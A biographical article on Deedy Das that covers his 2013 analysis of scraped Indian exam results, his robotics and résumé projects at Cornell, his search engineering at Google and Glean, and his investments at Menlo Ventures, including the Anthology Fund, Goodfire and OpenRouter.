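# Deedy Das: from Cornell and Google Search to Glean and Menlo Ventures

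## Cornell and the student work that first made him known

Debarghya Das, who goes by Deedy, is a software engineer turned venture capitalist. He finished two computer science degrees at Cornell University in 2014 and started at Facebook in January 2015. He moved to Google in 2016, where he worked on Search, and in 2019 he joined Glean, a startup that builds search for companies' own documents, before it had a product. He describes these moves in Stack Overflow's *Deedy Das*, a podcast interview. The 2016 date comes from Infinity Compliance's *Who is Deedy Das?*, a repost of a news profile, which also dates his move to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures to March 2024. He became a partner there in September 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Celebrating Deedy Das' Promotion to Partner* (2025), and Slush's *Deedy Das*, his speaker page for the startup conference's 2026 edition, still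 lists him as a partner. He also writes about technology to a large following on X.

Das left school, La Martiniere for Boys in Kolkata, in May 2011. According to his CV, he finished a bachelor's degree three years later, in May 2014, and a Master of Engineering that December. (The online copy is dated June 2019 but still lists him at Facebook, so the text is probably from around 2015.) He came to Cornell for physics but, by his own account, switched to computer science after about six months. He was then "obsessed with computer graphics" until he decided that the best work in graphics needed a PhD. Towards the end of his studies he drifted to machine learning and information retrieval, the study of how search works.

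He spent the summer of 2013 at Google, on the YouTube team that built the tools for adding and editing machine-generated captions. The next summer he led work on the administrators' interface for a new platform at Coursera, the online course company. He got that job through a fellowship from the venture capital firm KPCB, which by his count took 52 of 2,500 applicants. His CV, written for job applications, also lists a meme generator for Phabricator, an open-source tool for software teams, and a tongue-controlled game from Cornell's phonetics lab, which he calls a breakthrough.

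### The exam results of June 2013

Das got into the Indian newspapers with a long Quora post, "Hacking into the Indian Education System", published on 4 June 2013, a few weeks into his Google internship. The post was about the Council for the Indian School Certificate Examinations (CISCE), an independent board that runs two national exams, the ICSE at the end of class 10 and the ISC at the end of class 12. Scientific American's *Cornell Student Scrapes Indian Exam Results, Exposes the System's Flaws* explains that Indian colleges admit students by cut-off marks, some as high as 99 or 100 per cent, so a point or two can decide where someone studies and what it costs.

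Two of Das's friends had just taken the exams and wanted their marks early. Accounts differ on whether he managed this. IBTimes India's *ICSE website hacked* (2013) reports that he saw the results before their release. But Das told the Times of India that he made real progress only three or four days after the board had announced them (Arora, 2013, *Indian student in Cornell University hacks into ICSE, ISC database*), and Scientific American also reports that his first attempt failed. The later date is more likely, and it would rule out the most serious charge, that he had early access to the results.

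To look up a result, a student entered a four-digit school code followed by a three-digit student number. School codes ran from 4001 to 5568 for the ICSE and from 9001 to 9793 for the ISC. Student numbers started at 001 in every school and went up one at a time. The page didn't ask for a password or date of birth, so anyone who entered a valid number could see that student's marks. Because the numbers were sequential, a script could take each school code in turn and request student 001, then 002, and so on until the results stopped. Das ran his script on a few machines and collected all the results, 26 megabytes of data, in four or five hours.

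According to press reports, Das collected about 150,000 ICSE and 65,000 ISC results. The Ministry of Human Resource Development's *Results of Secondary and Higher Secondary Examinations 2013* (2017) lists 140,910 ICSE and 64,045 ISC candidates. The press figures are therefore slightly high, and he had results for nearly every ICSE and ISC candidate in the country.

People first argued about whether this was hacking, a question Das had invited with his title. Pranesh Prakash, policy director at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, told Arora that the job took no "real technical skills". Hackaday likewise wrote in *hacking high school exams and foiling them with statistics* (2013) that scraping an open server "isn't much of a hack", and praised only the analysis. Venugopal and Subramanian (2013) reported in The Hindu that Das defended himself by saying he had not broken into anything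 and had only read what the site would show to anyone who entered a number.

Das can be criticised for downloading the files without permission and for what they contained. Some of Hackaday's readers argued that authorisation depends on what the people running a server intended, not on what the machine allows, and nobody intended a stranger to download the names and marks of some 200,000 teenagers. Youth Ki Awaaz (2017) recalled that many outlets had reported a violation of students' privacy and a major hacking incident, and thought the hacking description silly. The privacy description is more accurate, because the data was exposed, though someone else had created the exposure before Das found it. It is unclear who was responsible. Hackaday reported that the data was on the board's server, while the council told The Hindu that it does not publish results online and passes them to third parties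 such as media organisations. After the post, the site began to monitor its visitors' addresses.

### Thirty-three missing marks

The lasting part of the post was Das's analysis of the data. He plotted how many students got each mark. With this many candidates, the plot should have been a fairly smooth hump, but it was a row of spikes that Hackaday compared to a hedgehog. The ICSE pass mark was 35, and no student had received 33 of the 66 possible marks from 35 to 100. The missing marks included 36, 37, 39 and 41. Most odd numbers up to 93 were absent, along with a few even ones (56, 68, 70, 82, 84), but every mark from 94 to 100 appeared. The same 33 marks were missing in all six subjects he examined, from Hindi to mathematics. In the ISC, he found 24 such gaps between 40 and 100.

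Luck can't plausibly explain why nobody got a 41. Suppose that 1 student in 100 would normally get that mark. The chance that one particular student doesn't is 0.99, and the chance that none of 150,000 does is 0.99^150,000, or about 10^-655. If only 1 student in 1,000 would normally get a 41, the chance is still around 10^-65. Students' marks aren't quite independent, since they share teachers and examiners, but no plausible correction for that would make the result likely. This calculation covers only one mark in one subject. Bhubaneswar Mishra, a computer scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that the pattern was "statistically impossible".

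This rules out chance but does not show what produced the gaps. Das went further than his data when he wrote that the marks showed tampering, a word that suggests someone deliberately altered results. A routine scaling rule could leave the same gaps. The board has not published its formula, but suppose a rule stretched part of the scale so that raw marks of 40, 41 and 42 became 40, 42 and 44. If the board applied that rule nationwide, nobody would receive a 41 or a 43, even though no one had altered an individual paper and all the candidates remained in the right order.

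Hackaday's readers offered other innocent explanations. The board might have converted marks out of, say, 66 into percentages, which would make some percentages impossible. Or most questions might have been worth two marks, which would make odd totals scarce. But simple rescaling should leave gaps all the way up, and there were none above 93. It is also hard to see why Hindi and mathematics papers would be designed to miss exactly the same numbers. The explanation that still seems best came from the blog Noenthuda, which proposed that the board used one conversion table for every subject, stretching the middle of the range and squeezing the top end.

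Squeezing the marks into fewer values matters more than the coverage suggested. If 33 of the 101 whole marks from 0 to 100 never appear, at most 68 are in use, so a board that begins with raw marks spread over the full range must give some students with different raw marks the same published mark. Other differences grow. The next mark that anyone received above 54 was 58, so if those two came from neighbouring raw marks, a one-mark difference from an examiner became four marks on the certificate. This could have lost some students college places even if nobody did anything wrong.

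Gerry Arathoon, the council's chief executive, at first declined to comment. The council then said that it standardises results, as examining bodies generally do, to allow for papers that are harder in some years and for differences among hundreds of examiners. Teachers supported this explanation in The Hindu, and one rejected the word "tampering". The American SAT similarly converts raw scores into scaled ones.

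But the reply didn't explain what Das had found. A correction for difficulty should differ by subject, since the Hindi and mathematics papers won't be equally hard in a given year. Different corrections would leave different gaps, but the gaps were identical across subjects. The council also didn't release the raw marks or the formula. Das complained to Scientific American that the board had been passing off standardised scores as raw ones, a narrower and much better supported accusation than tampering. By then he had partly backed away from the tampering claim. He told Mail Today that whether the cause was tampering or some policy, "something is definitely wrong". A senior teacher saw nothing odd in the large number of 35s, because examiners nudge borderline candidates up to a pass, but could not explain to The Hindu why nobody had an 85 or a 91.

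Later data went against the council's explanation. The news site The Quint reported in *How CBSE, ISC Cheated You by Moderating Marks Unfairly* (2017) that the same 24 marks were absent from every ISC paper in every year from 2012 to 2016. A rule that adjusts for each year's difficulty should not produce the same gaps five years running. That July the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think-tank, published a brief, *The Great Indian Exam Debacle*, in which Bhattacharji and Kingdon (2017) attributed the gaps to, "in all likelihood", a faulty program that processed the raw marks. In 2013, neither side had proposed this explanation. They dated the fault back more than a decade and wrote that the board had silently fixed it in the 2017 results. Bhattacharji and Kingdon accept moderation as a sound statistical process but accuse Indian boards of using the name to cover inflated marks.

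So Das was right that something was wrong, but probably mistaken about what it was. It is harder to tell how much he contributed to the council's later change of method. Scientific American had thought such a change "highly unlikely", and it took four years. The Quint credits its own 2016 investigation. Bhattacharji says he and Das were the first to collate and analyse the two big national boards' scores, in 2013, but he is not a neutral source. According to 5 Dariya News' *CISCE only award grace marks in the ICSE and ISC exams* (2018), the council said in January 2018 that it would keep grace marks for borderline cases and publish how many it gave, which is close to the openness Das had asked for.

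He returned to the subject in 2017, when he was an engineer in New York, and collected the results of more than a million class 12 students of the larger Central Board of Secondary Education. The Quint's *Quint Accesses CBSE '17 Results* (2017) used them to show a huge spike at 95, the highest mark the board allowed when it raised scores. This time he asked for transparency about who got the extra marks and how many they got, and he did not use the word "tampering" in the remarks The Quint printed.

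### PlanIt

In his last year at Cornell, Das was the second of four authors on *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014), a paper about getting robots to move through a room without annoying the people in it. A planner that minimises distance can send a robot between a viewer and the television. Engineers had dealt with this by writing rules by hand or having experts demonstrate good paths, which is slow and expensive. *PlanIt* used feedback from the public instead. Visitors to a website watched videos, mostly under 15 seconds long, of a simulated robot crossing a bedroom or living room, and labelled stretches of its path good, neutral or bad. The team gathered labels for 2,500 paths in 122 rooms.

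From the labels they fitted a cost function, a formula that scores each point in a room by how unwelcome a robot would be there. The cost of a path is the product of the costs of its points. For each of six activities, such as watching, working or walking, the formula uses the robot's angle to the person and either its distance from them or, where person and object are far apart, where it crosses the line between them. It has 30 parameters in all. A viewer who labels a stretch bad doesn't say why, and in a busy room the robot may be disturbing several people at once. So the fitting alternates between two steps. It uses the current parameters to estimate how likely each activity is to have been the one disturbed at each point of a bad stretch, then refits the parameters using those likelihoods as weights.

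For the main test, the team took pairs of paths in rooms that were new to the model. Users had rated one path in each pair better than the other, and the team counted how often each method put the two in the wrong order.

| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 52% | 48% |
| Best hand-written rule | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 27% | 17% |

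The learned model easily beats chance, and its better version also beats the best rule written by experts, which counted how often a path interfered with someone. But its lead over that rule is only 3 points in bedrooms and 6 in living rooms, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points on each figure, so it could be noise. A model trained on bedrooms does slightly worse than the rule on new bedrooms. Jain and colleagues suspect that bedrooms are harder to learn from because theirs held more activities, an average of three against about two. The clearer benefit is that the method needs less work from experts, since clicks on videos by untrained strangers were enough to match or beat the experts' rule. The team also ran the model on a real PR2 robot. Without the learned preferences, the robot took the shortest path and blocked a man's view of a football match.

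The PlanIt paper is competent work and reports its weaker results alongside its better ones. It doesn't show how much of the work was Das's, because it doesn't list each author's contribution. One of the methods it uses for comparison is an earlier algorithm by Ashesh Jain, the first author, and Ashutosh Saxena, the last, so the two had begun this line of research before Das joined the lab in January 2014. That is consistent with Das's CV, where he writes that he worked with them to create PlanIt.

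### A résumé template

Das's other project that year was much less ambitious, and he made it alone. On 30 April 2014, shortly before he graduated, he put a résumé template on the code-sharing site GitHub. Writing as deedy (2014), he explains in *Deedy-Resume* that companies scan résumés for keywords but want a single page, especially from undergraduates, while the usual templates for LaTeX, the typesetting system common in science, suited longer documents. His template fits everything into two uneven columns. He released it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it and listed its faults, chiefly that a column with too much in it spills onto a second page.

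On 3 November 2024 the template had 4,790 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and 1,266 forks, which are copies people made to adapt for themselves. Neither number measures how many résumés were sent to employers, and both may leave out people who used it on online LaTeX editors. The engineering is simple, but Das had noticed what students like him needed in the month they needed it. Ten years later, the page still had 48 open issues from people trying to get the template to work.

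## Search engineering at Google and Glean

Das is the main source for what he did between 2015 and early 2024. He described the work in interviews and blog posts, some written to recruit engineers for his employer, and the companies he has worked for repeat much of his account. Outsiders can judge whether his technical explanations make sense, but mostly not how much of the work was his.

Das spent his first year after Cornell at Facebook in New York. New engineers there went through an intense bootcamp, and he told Stack Overflow that he was writing code practically from day one. Six months in, his manager called him to a meeting where he expected to be fired but was promoted instead. He credits the promotion to small internal tools he had built for colleagues on top of his main job. When he moved to Google in 2016, someone told him not to expect to be productive for six months, which he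 thought was absurd.

### Working out what a query refers to

Das sorts searches by how often people make them. He estimates that about 10 per cent of each day's searches are ones Google has never received before. The middle group consists of fairly specific requests that a good number of people share, such as cheat codes for the video game Doom 3. His team worked on the top group, called head queries, a small set of very common searches for names, places, films, sports scores and share prices.

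Suppose someone asks how tall Obama is. The search engine has to work out which part of the query names something, and what it names. "Obama" could be Barack Obama, his wife, one of his daughters or a film with that title. Choosing between them is part of query understanding, which also covers what kind of answer the person needs. Past searches help, because if nearly everyone who types only "Obama" goes on to read about the former president, he is the best guess. The software must also recognise "how tall" as a request for a height. It then only has to look up the height in the knowledge graph, Google's database of people, places and things and the relations between them. Finally, it decides whether to show the answer at the top of the page or just show ordinary links, which engineers call triggering.

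Google could instead look for the height in web pages, but a page that contains both "Obama" and "tall" may be about something else, and a page with a cricket score may be ten minutes out of date. A structured record avoids both problems, but it is expensive to build and maintain. It is worthwhile mainly when many people want the same fact, so Google concentrated on head queries. Das dates that effort to roughly 2010 to 2018. When Stack Overflow's interviewer asked whether he had seen the beginnings of today's AI answers in it, he said "Not really". His team handled a small set of structured requests, while language models work best on the messier queries in the middle.

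Most people will have seen Das's search work through sports. He told Analytics India Magazine, while he was at Glean, that he had expanded and developed the cricket feature on Search and had also worked on Google's Assistant, news feed and notifications. Glean's profile describes him as a former tech lead (an engineer who directs a project's technical work) on sports and "knowledge ranking quality" across the New York, Tel Aviv and Bangalore offices. *Menlo Welcomes New AI Infrastructure Investor Deedy Das* (Menlo Ventures, 2024) makes the broadest claim, calling the sports scores and statistics on Google "a glimpse of Deedy's work". That is fair if "glimpse" means he was one of the people who built them. The narrower claim about cricket is safer, though "expanded" suggests that some version of the feature already existed.

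### Why he left Google

Das gave his reasons in a 2019 essay, *Why I Left Google*. In March 2022, in the first of his posts titled *Why you should join Glean* on Glean's blog, he summed them up as slow execution, low technical growth, limited monetary upside and "mis-incentivized professional growth".

Das thought Google had come to focus on promotions instead of customers. If a promotion depends on work that looks impressive to reviewers, an engineer has a reason to launch something new instead of fixing an existing product, even when users would prefer the fix. On technical growth, he complained that engineers at Google become skilled in internal tools that other companies don't have, so the longer they stay, the less of their knowledge they can use elsewhere. He also thought executives had grown more averse to risk as the company got bigger, and he told Analytics India Magazine that Google's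 talent pool had become diluted.

These are one engineer's impressions of a large company, and Das cautioned against generalising from them. The 2022 summary also appeared in a post meant to persuade engineers to leave companies like Google, so he had reason to emphasise his complaints. But he didn't extend them to the product. A month later, in the second post of the series, he wrote that building a worthy competitor to Google Search seemed "technically nearly impossible".

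Before he left, he had an offer to join the planning team at Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google. The job was in New York, his favourite city, and he was thrilled by it, but he felt something was not right and turned it down. The second blog post may partly explain why, although he wrote it three years later and doesn't mention Waymo. In it, he argues that people have only one career and should choose a hard problem where success is under their control. He gives self-driving cars as an example of the opposite, since regulators or an unsolved technical problem could delay them for years.

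Das expected business software to be safer. He wrote that if you meet a need and sell the product, "nothing stops you from succeeding as a business". This is too strong, since he acknowledged in the same post that several companies had already tried to build workplace search and many had failed. He argued that they hadn't built "true" enterprise search, by which he meant search that covers all of a company's applications, respects permissions and reads whole documents. That might be right, but it is easy to explain any company's failure this way.

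### Scio

The company Das joined in 2019 was called Scio, a name nobody knew how to pronounce. It had fewer than ten people and no product, and it had just raised a $15 million Series A round from the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Kleiner Perkins. Kleiner Perkins had run the fellowship that took Das to Coursera in 2014. To save on rent, the team worked in an unused Kleiner Perkins office, where people occasionally asked them who they were.

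Glean's chief executive, Arvind Jain, had been a distinguished engineer at Google and had co-founded the data security company Rubrik. He told the venture firm Peak XV that he spent Glean's first year as a recruiter and left the coding to people who were better at it. This is the closest Jain comes to describing Das's job, and he credits the early engineers as a group.

The idea came partly from Moma, Google's internal search engine. According to *Building Robust Enterprise Search with LLMs and Traditional IR*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML of an interview Das gave in April 2023, engineers who left Google found it hard to work without Moma. Das also says that Google employees joked about Moma because it was so much worse than the public search engine. Both can be true, since a poor search tool is still better than none. But why couldn't a company so good at web search search its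 own documents well?

### Why enterprise search is hard

Enterprise search covers one organisation's own documents, messages and tickets, and shows each person only what they are allowed to see. Das (2023) explained in *How Enterprise Search Will Fundamentally Change the Way Companies Work*, written for the IEEE Computer Society, that it follows the same basic steps as web search. The software collects the documents, indexes them, retrieves those that match a query and ranks them, but each step is harder inside a company.

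A web search engine collects pages that anyone can read, but an enterprise search engine has to connect to each application a company uses through its API, the interface an application offers to other software. Das says most companies use more than a hundred online applications. The search engine also has to copy new material almost as soon as someone writes it, because employees often want what changed that morning. All of this depends on the application makers continuing to allow access. By late 2025 several had limited it, and Das complained about this in Latent Space's podcast interview *Anthropic, Glean & OpenRouter* (2025). He argued that Glean takes no revenue from Slack, for example, because it shows Slack messages only to people who already pay for Slack. That argument is reasonable, but it won't persuade a company that wants to sell its own search product.

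Permissions are the next difficulty. If someone restricts a Google Doc at 10:00, it shouldn't appear at 10:05 in the results of a colleague who has lost access. The search engine therefore needs an up-to-date copy of every document's access list as well as its text, and two people who type the same words may need different results. A permissions mistake is much worse than a bad ranking because it could show an employee other people's salaries or plans for redundancies.

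Das thinks ranking may be the hardest part of enterprise search. Google improves its results using records of which ones people click. He gave Latent Space a rough calculation to show why this fails inside a company. If 10,000 employees each make two to five searches a day, which he considers a lot, the company gets 20,000 to 50,000 searches a day. He puts Google's figure at nearly 10 billion, which is about 200,000 to 500,000 times as many. Employees' searches also have much less in common, which makes the gap worse. Many people may look up "benefits" or "payroll", but beyond that an accountant and an engineer want different things, and a larger share of queries is new each day. Most documents will never get enough clicks to indicate their quality.

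Das explains Moma the same way. Google's engineers had the same skills when they worked on internal search, but they didn't have the clicks. He calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible, but Google may also have put less effort into a tool for staff because it earns its money from public search.

### Finding a ticket

The remedy he describes is to use evidence that doesn't depend on past searches. An enterprise search engine can use a person's role, current projects, manager and closest colleagues, as well as records of who has opened a document in the application where it is stored. If a colleague you message often has just been reading a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking bugs and tasks, that ticket is more likely to be the one you want.

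Suppose an engineer searches for "login timeout". The software adds related terms, such as "sign-in" and "session expired", retrieves everything that matches, and removes what she isn't allowed to open. Two tickets remain near the top. One is a closed ticket from three years ago with her exact words in the title. The other, "Users signed out too early", is from yesterday, and two of her teammates have been reading it this morning.

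Suppose the software scores each ticket from 0 to 1 on three things. How well the text matches counts for half of the total, how recent the ticket is for a fifth, and how much her close colleagues have been reading it for three tenths. (These numbers are invented, and a real system would use many more signals.) The old ticket gets 0.9 for text, 0.1 for recency and 0 for colleagues, a total of 0.47. The new one gets 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, a total of 0.72. The old ticket would have won easily on text alone, and with only text and recency the two would be nearly tied, at 0.47 and 0.48. Her colleagues' reading puts the new ticket clearly ahead, and the software can measure that reading without anyone having clicked on a search result.

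The method should help least when someone has just joined and has no close colleagues yet, or is looking for something outside their team's usual work, which is when people especially need search. It also requires the employer's software to track who reads what. But it fits the problem well, and Das doesn't claim it solves everything. In the 2023 interview he said that good search comes mostly from slow, honest tuning of many components, including methods from the 1970s and 1980s, and that buyers could learn little about quality from rivals' talk of AI-powered search.

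Das told Latent Space that Glean's ranking beat every application's built-in search in the company's own tests. In the same interview, he said that Glean's engineers would look at a customer's queries and results and be unable to tell which ranking was right. As he put it, "We have actually no idea what we're doing here." If the engineers couldn't recognise the right ranking, they couldn't fully trust their tests of it, so his claim deserves some doubt.

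Customers did pay for it, which is better evidence, but employees also had to remember to use it. A search tool doesn't spread from person to person as a messaging app does. So Glean asked customers to let it take over the new-tab page in employees' browsers, and it offered a browser extension that replaced other applications' search bars with its own. It also added a feed of popular documents and a list of places where colleagues had mentioned the user. Das told Analytics India Magazine that Glean retained users about as well as YouTube or Facebook did. Some of that retention must be due to the new-tab page, which employees see whether or not they look for it.

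### From engineer to product lead

For its first two years, the company had test customers but no paying ones. Setting up a customer initially took about a day of working through a long list of commands in a Google Doc, but by early 2022 it took half an hour. The first test customers, including Okta and Grammarly, became paying customers in 2021. By then the company had renamed itself Glean, and in March 2022 it had nearly 100 staff.

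Das moved from writing code to managing engineers. By 2022, his team handled everything from indexing to the finished product for several kinds of search, including search for people and chat messages, according to *AI in Action E384*, a podcast episode from the recruitment firm Alldus. His 2023 article for the IEEE Computer Society describes him as leading several engineering teams.

His last job there was to lead product on Glean Assistant, the company's second product line. The assistant uses a language model to write an answer from the company's documents, whereas search returns a list of them. In the 2023 article he wrote that this was difficult because models state false things as fact, they are expensive to run, there is little feedback to train them on, and they can leak information past permissions. A model trained on all of a company's files might reveal their contents to anyone.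 The usual solution is to search first, with the user's own permissions, and give the model only the documents that come back, so the quality of the search limits the quality of the answers. That made Glean's three years of work on search before ChatGPT more valuable, and Das is right to object when people say the company was simply lucky with AI. Its timing was lucky, though, as he more or less concedes when he says that AI sped up its sales.

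He told Stack Overflow that the assistant grew to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. If so, it grew quickly, because in April 2023 he was still describing an early version, Glean Chat, as one of several experiments, and he left less than a year later. Menlo Ventures calls the assistant a significant portion of Glean's revenue, which is believable, since the whole company did not reach $100 million in ARR until about February 2025.

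By the end, he said, he was doing the same thing every day: talking to customers, agreeing on what Glean would and wouldn't build for them, and delivering it. He felt he wasn't learning much, and Glean, with 400 people, was no longer the company he had joined. He had a similar complaint about Google, a far larger company, which suggests that he prefers the first few years of building something. He thought about starting his own company, then joined Menlo Ventures in March 2024.

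### His titles, and how much of Glean's growth was his

Sources usually call Das a "founding engineer" of Glean, meaning an engineer hired before a startup has a product, or a member of its "founding team". Both descriptions are accurate, but he was not a founder. Kleiner Perkins' *Glean* lists three founders, Jain, T. R. Vishwanath and Tony Gentilcore, and Contrary Research adds a fourth, Piyush Prahladka. Analytics India Magazine and the summary of his interview in dojo.live's *How to Build AI for Enterprise* (2023) call Das "the" founding engineer, which is wrong if it means he was the only one.

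Sources also differ on Das's role in creating the assistant. Menlo Ventures calls him its "creator and product lead", while his speaker page at the business school INSEAD says he "co-created and led" it. The second is more likely, because such a product needs a team, and Das told Stack Overflow only that he "sort of led product" on it. The INSEAD page gives the revenue as "$X0M+", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

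The figures for the company's growth need dates, because Glean grew a great deal after he had gone.

| | When Das joined (2019) | Around his departure (early 2024) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fewer than 10 | 300 to 400 | Nearly 800 (March 2025) |
| Valuation | Not reported | $2.2 billion | $7.2 billion (June 2025) |

Menlo Ventures says Glean had more than 300 staff, and Das says about 400. The $2.2 billion valuation fits the timing, because Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Glean aiming to build the ‘Google for Work,’ raises $260M*, reported that Glean's $4.6 billion valuation that September was double the figure six months earlier. The $7.2 billion valuation came from a later round, which Fortune (2025) dates to June 2025. The blurb for his Latent Space podcast interview describes Glean's rise to $7 billion alongside his own career. More than two thirds of that value came after he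 left, although some of it surely rests on what he and the other early engineers built.

Glean (2026) announced in May that it had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, triple the figure 15 months earlier. The AI Economy's *Glean Triples Revenue in 15 Months, Surpasses $300 Million ARR* pointed out that "recurring" is a generous word, because customers pay according to use and could use less next year. In September Jain told Dina (2026), in *‘Very easily replaceable’*, that the company had no plans to raise more money and no concrete plans to list its shares.

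Glean also has much stronger competition than in Das's time. While he worked there, he argued that big technology companies wouldn't bother with enterprise search because the effort was too great for the reward. In November 2025, while still holding Glean stock, he said much the same of the AI labs, arguing that their engineers had joined to work on models and not "to build Google Drive connectors". This has turned out about half right. Anthropic now sells a rival product for office work, Claude Cowork, and Riley (2026) reported in *Glean unveils Tau desktop workspace, claims token-cost edge over Claude* that Glean was publishing its own tests against Cowork in August. But some customers now use Glean with Claude, so that Claude gets a company's information from Glean instead of searching a hundred systems itself.

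## Investing at Menlo Ventures since 2024

Das got his job at Menlo Ventures partly through Twitter. Tim Tully, a partner there and a former chief technology officer of the software company Splunk, met him in San Francisco. The two then spent weeks discussing the future of vector databases in direct messages, and Das sent papers and articles to support his arguments. A vector database stores text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Tully had invested in Pinecone, which sells vector databases. Menlo Ventures announced on 14 March 2024 that Das was joining as a principal, the rank below partner. It made him a partner on 15 September 2025.

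Das told Stack Overflow that he had never considered venture capital and had thought of it as "the dark side". He didn't want to work in finance or get an MBA. He changed his mind as he talked to people about working with very young companies. At Glean he had learned how a startup hires, sells and grows, and he thought first-time founders needed help with those things from someone who also understood the technology.

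Most of what is known about his work since then comes from Menlo, which has an interest in promoting him. In its press release on his promotion, Menlo Ventures (2025) credited his four years at Glean with growth to more than 700 staff and a $7 billion valuation. Glean reached those figures only after he left.

### The Anthology Fund

Each partner at a venture firm like Menlo normally makes only a few investments a year. The firm tries to buy a large stake and to lead each round, which usually means setting the terms and putting in the most money. It doesn't fund competitors of the companies it backs. Large stakes matter because a fund makes most of its money from a few successes. If a startup sells for $1 billion, a 15 per cent stake is worth $150 million, but a 1 per cent stake is worth $10 million, which makes little difference to a fund of several hundred million dollars.

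Das thought this model would miss too much of the AI boom because so many companies were starting at once and raising money quickly. The Anthology Fund, which Menlo launched in July 2024 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was meant to invest in more of them. It has $100 million, all of it from Menlo, according to Anthropic. In a September 2025 pitch to the Washington State Investment Board, a public investor that has backed Menlo since the early 1980s, Menlo Ventures (2025) described the Anthology Fund as money reserved within its main funds and set out a plan for spending it.

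| Stage | Money reserved | Planned cheques | Size of each cheque | Target stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $20 million | 35–40 | $300,000–$1 million | 1–10% |
| Seed | $40 million | 7–10 | $2–5 million | 15% |
| Series A and B | $40 million | 2–3 | $10–15 million | 15% |

Roughly three quarters of the planned cheques are pre-seed, but they account for only a fifth of the money. Their main purpose is to get Menlo into companies early. If a company does well, Menlo usually aims to lead the next round, and by then it knows the founders better than rival investors do.

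Anthropic gives the startups access to its products and research, and $25,000 in credits for its models. Menlo also promises them quarterly meetings with Anthropic's executives and an early look at planned releases. They don't have to build on Claude, according to the fund's page, Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*. Das told Stack Overflow that the fund would also help Anthropic shape its products around how startups use them. Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) lists "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic" as one of the fund's three kinds of investment. Since Menlo owns a lot of Anthropic, such an investment could pay off indirectly, but what is best for Anthropic won't always be best for the startup or for Menlo's other investors.

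It is hard to say how much of the fund is Das's work. On the day of his promotion, Menlo called him "instrumental in launching" it in one statement and credited him with "co-launching" it in another. The pitch to Washington State names Matt Murphy, a managing partner, as the fund's leader, and Das is one of six investors on the fund's page. The two statements also differ on how many companies the fund had backed, with 35 in one and more than 40 in the other.

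Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) gives the latest count, more than 60 companies by June 2026. That is above the 44 to 53 cheques in the plan, so Menlo has presumably written smaller cheques or added money. By then Menlo counted three exits (sales that let investors cash out). Microsoft had bought Fintool, the coding company Cursor had bought Graphite, and Cisco had announced it would buy Astrix Security. Menlo doesn't list any of the three as Das's investments.

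### His own investments

Menlo Ventures' profile of Das lists six companies. Menlo first backed three of them in 2024: Delphi, which makes digital versions of experts that can answer questions for them; OpenHands, an open-source system for automated programming; and Goodfire, a research lab. In 2025 it added OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models; Prime Intellect, which trains models on scattered computers; and the dictation app Wispr Flow. The list doesn't include Anthropic. Murphy led Menlo's first investment there in 2023, before Das arrived.

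Menlo's investment in OpenHands seems to conflict with the rule against funding competitors. A 2025 market report that Das co-wrote lists the company, then called All Hands, and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples of the same kind of product. Menlo may have decided that a small stake in a rival was harmless, or that it couldn't keep to the rule with a portfolio of 60 AI startups.

Das's involvement is best documented at Goodfire, where he sits on the board. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A model contains huge numbers of simple units called neurons. Nobody programs them individually, so even the model's developers can't directly see why it did something. Goodfire's platform, Ember, is meant to identify what the neurons represent, and it lets customers adjust them directly.

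Menlo first invested in Goodfire at the seed stage. It then led the company's $50 million Series A, which Pillsbury (2025), a law firm that advised on the deal, announced in April 2025. Anthropic also invested. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Das as Menlo's investor, so Menlo is not the only source for his role. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Menlo took part, but Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor. The round is a good sign for Das's judgement because a firm other than Menlo set the price.

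### OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 AI models through one interface and one bill. A developer who wants to try five models may otherwise need five accounts and five sets of code, but with OpenRouter only has to change the model's name in the request. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can choose among them on price or speed and try another if the first one fails. This makes it easier to switch away from any one AI company, including Anthropic, so Menlo has at least been willing to back a business that doesn't obviously favour its biggest holding.

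Menlo first invested in OpenRouter through Anthology. In June 2025 it announced in *Investing in OpenRouter, the One API for All AI* (2025) that it was "leading a $40 million Series A". That overstates Menlo's role, because OpenRouter (2025) described the $40 million as a seed round and a Series A combined, led by Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo. The research firm Sacra puts the Series A at $28 million, led by Menlo, which would leave $12 million for the seed. A year later, in Menlo's *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), Das and Murphy called the $40 million "our $40M investment". If that means Menlo's own money, it is wrong, because the total included money from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others.

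Das shares credit for the OpenRouter investment with Murphy. They wrote the 2026 post together, and Menlo's biography of Murphy lists OpenRouter among the investments he has led. Das was still a principal at the time of the Series A, and he is a board observer, who attends meetings but doesn't vote. Andreessen Horowitz can also claim some credit. Newcomer's *The Story of a Cap Table* prominently features Anjney Midha, then a general partner there, who had known OpenRouter's founder, Alex Atallah, for more than a decade.

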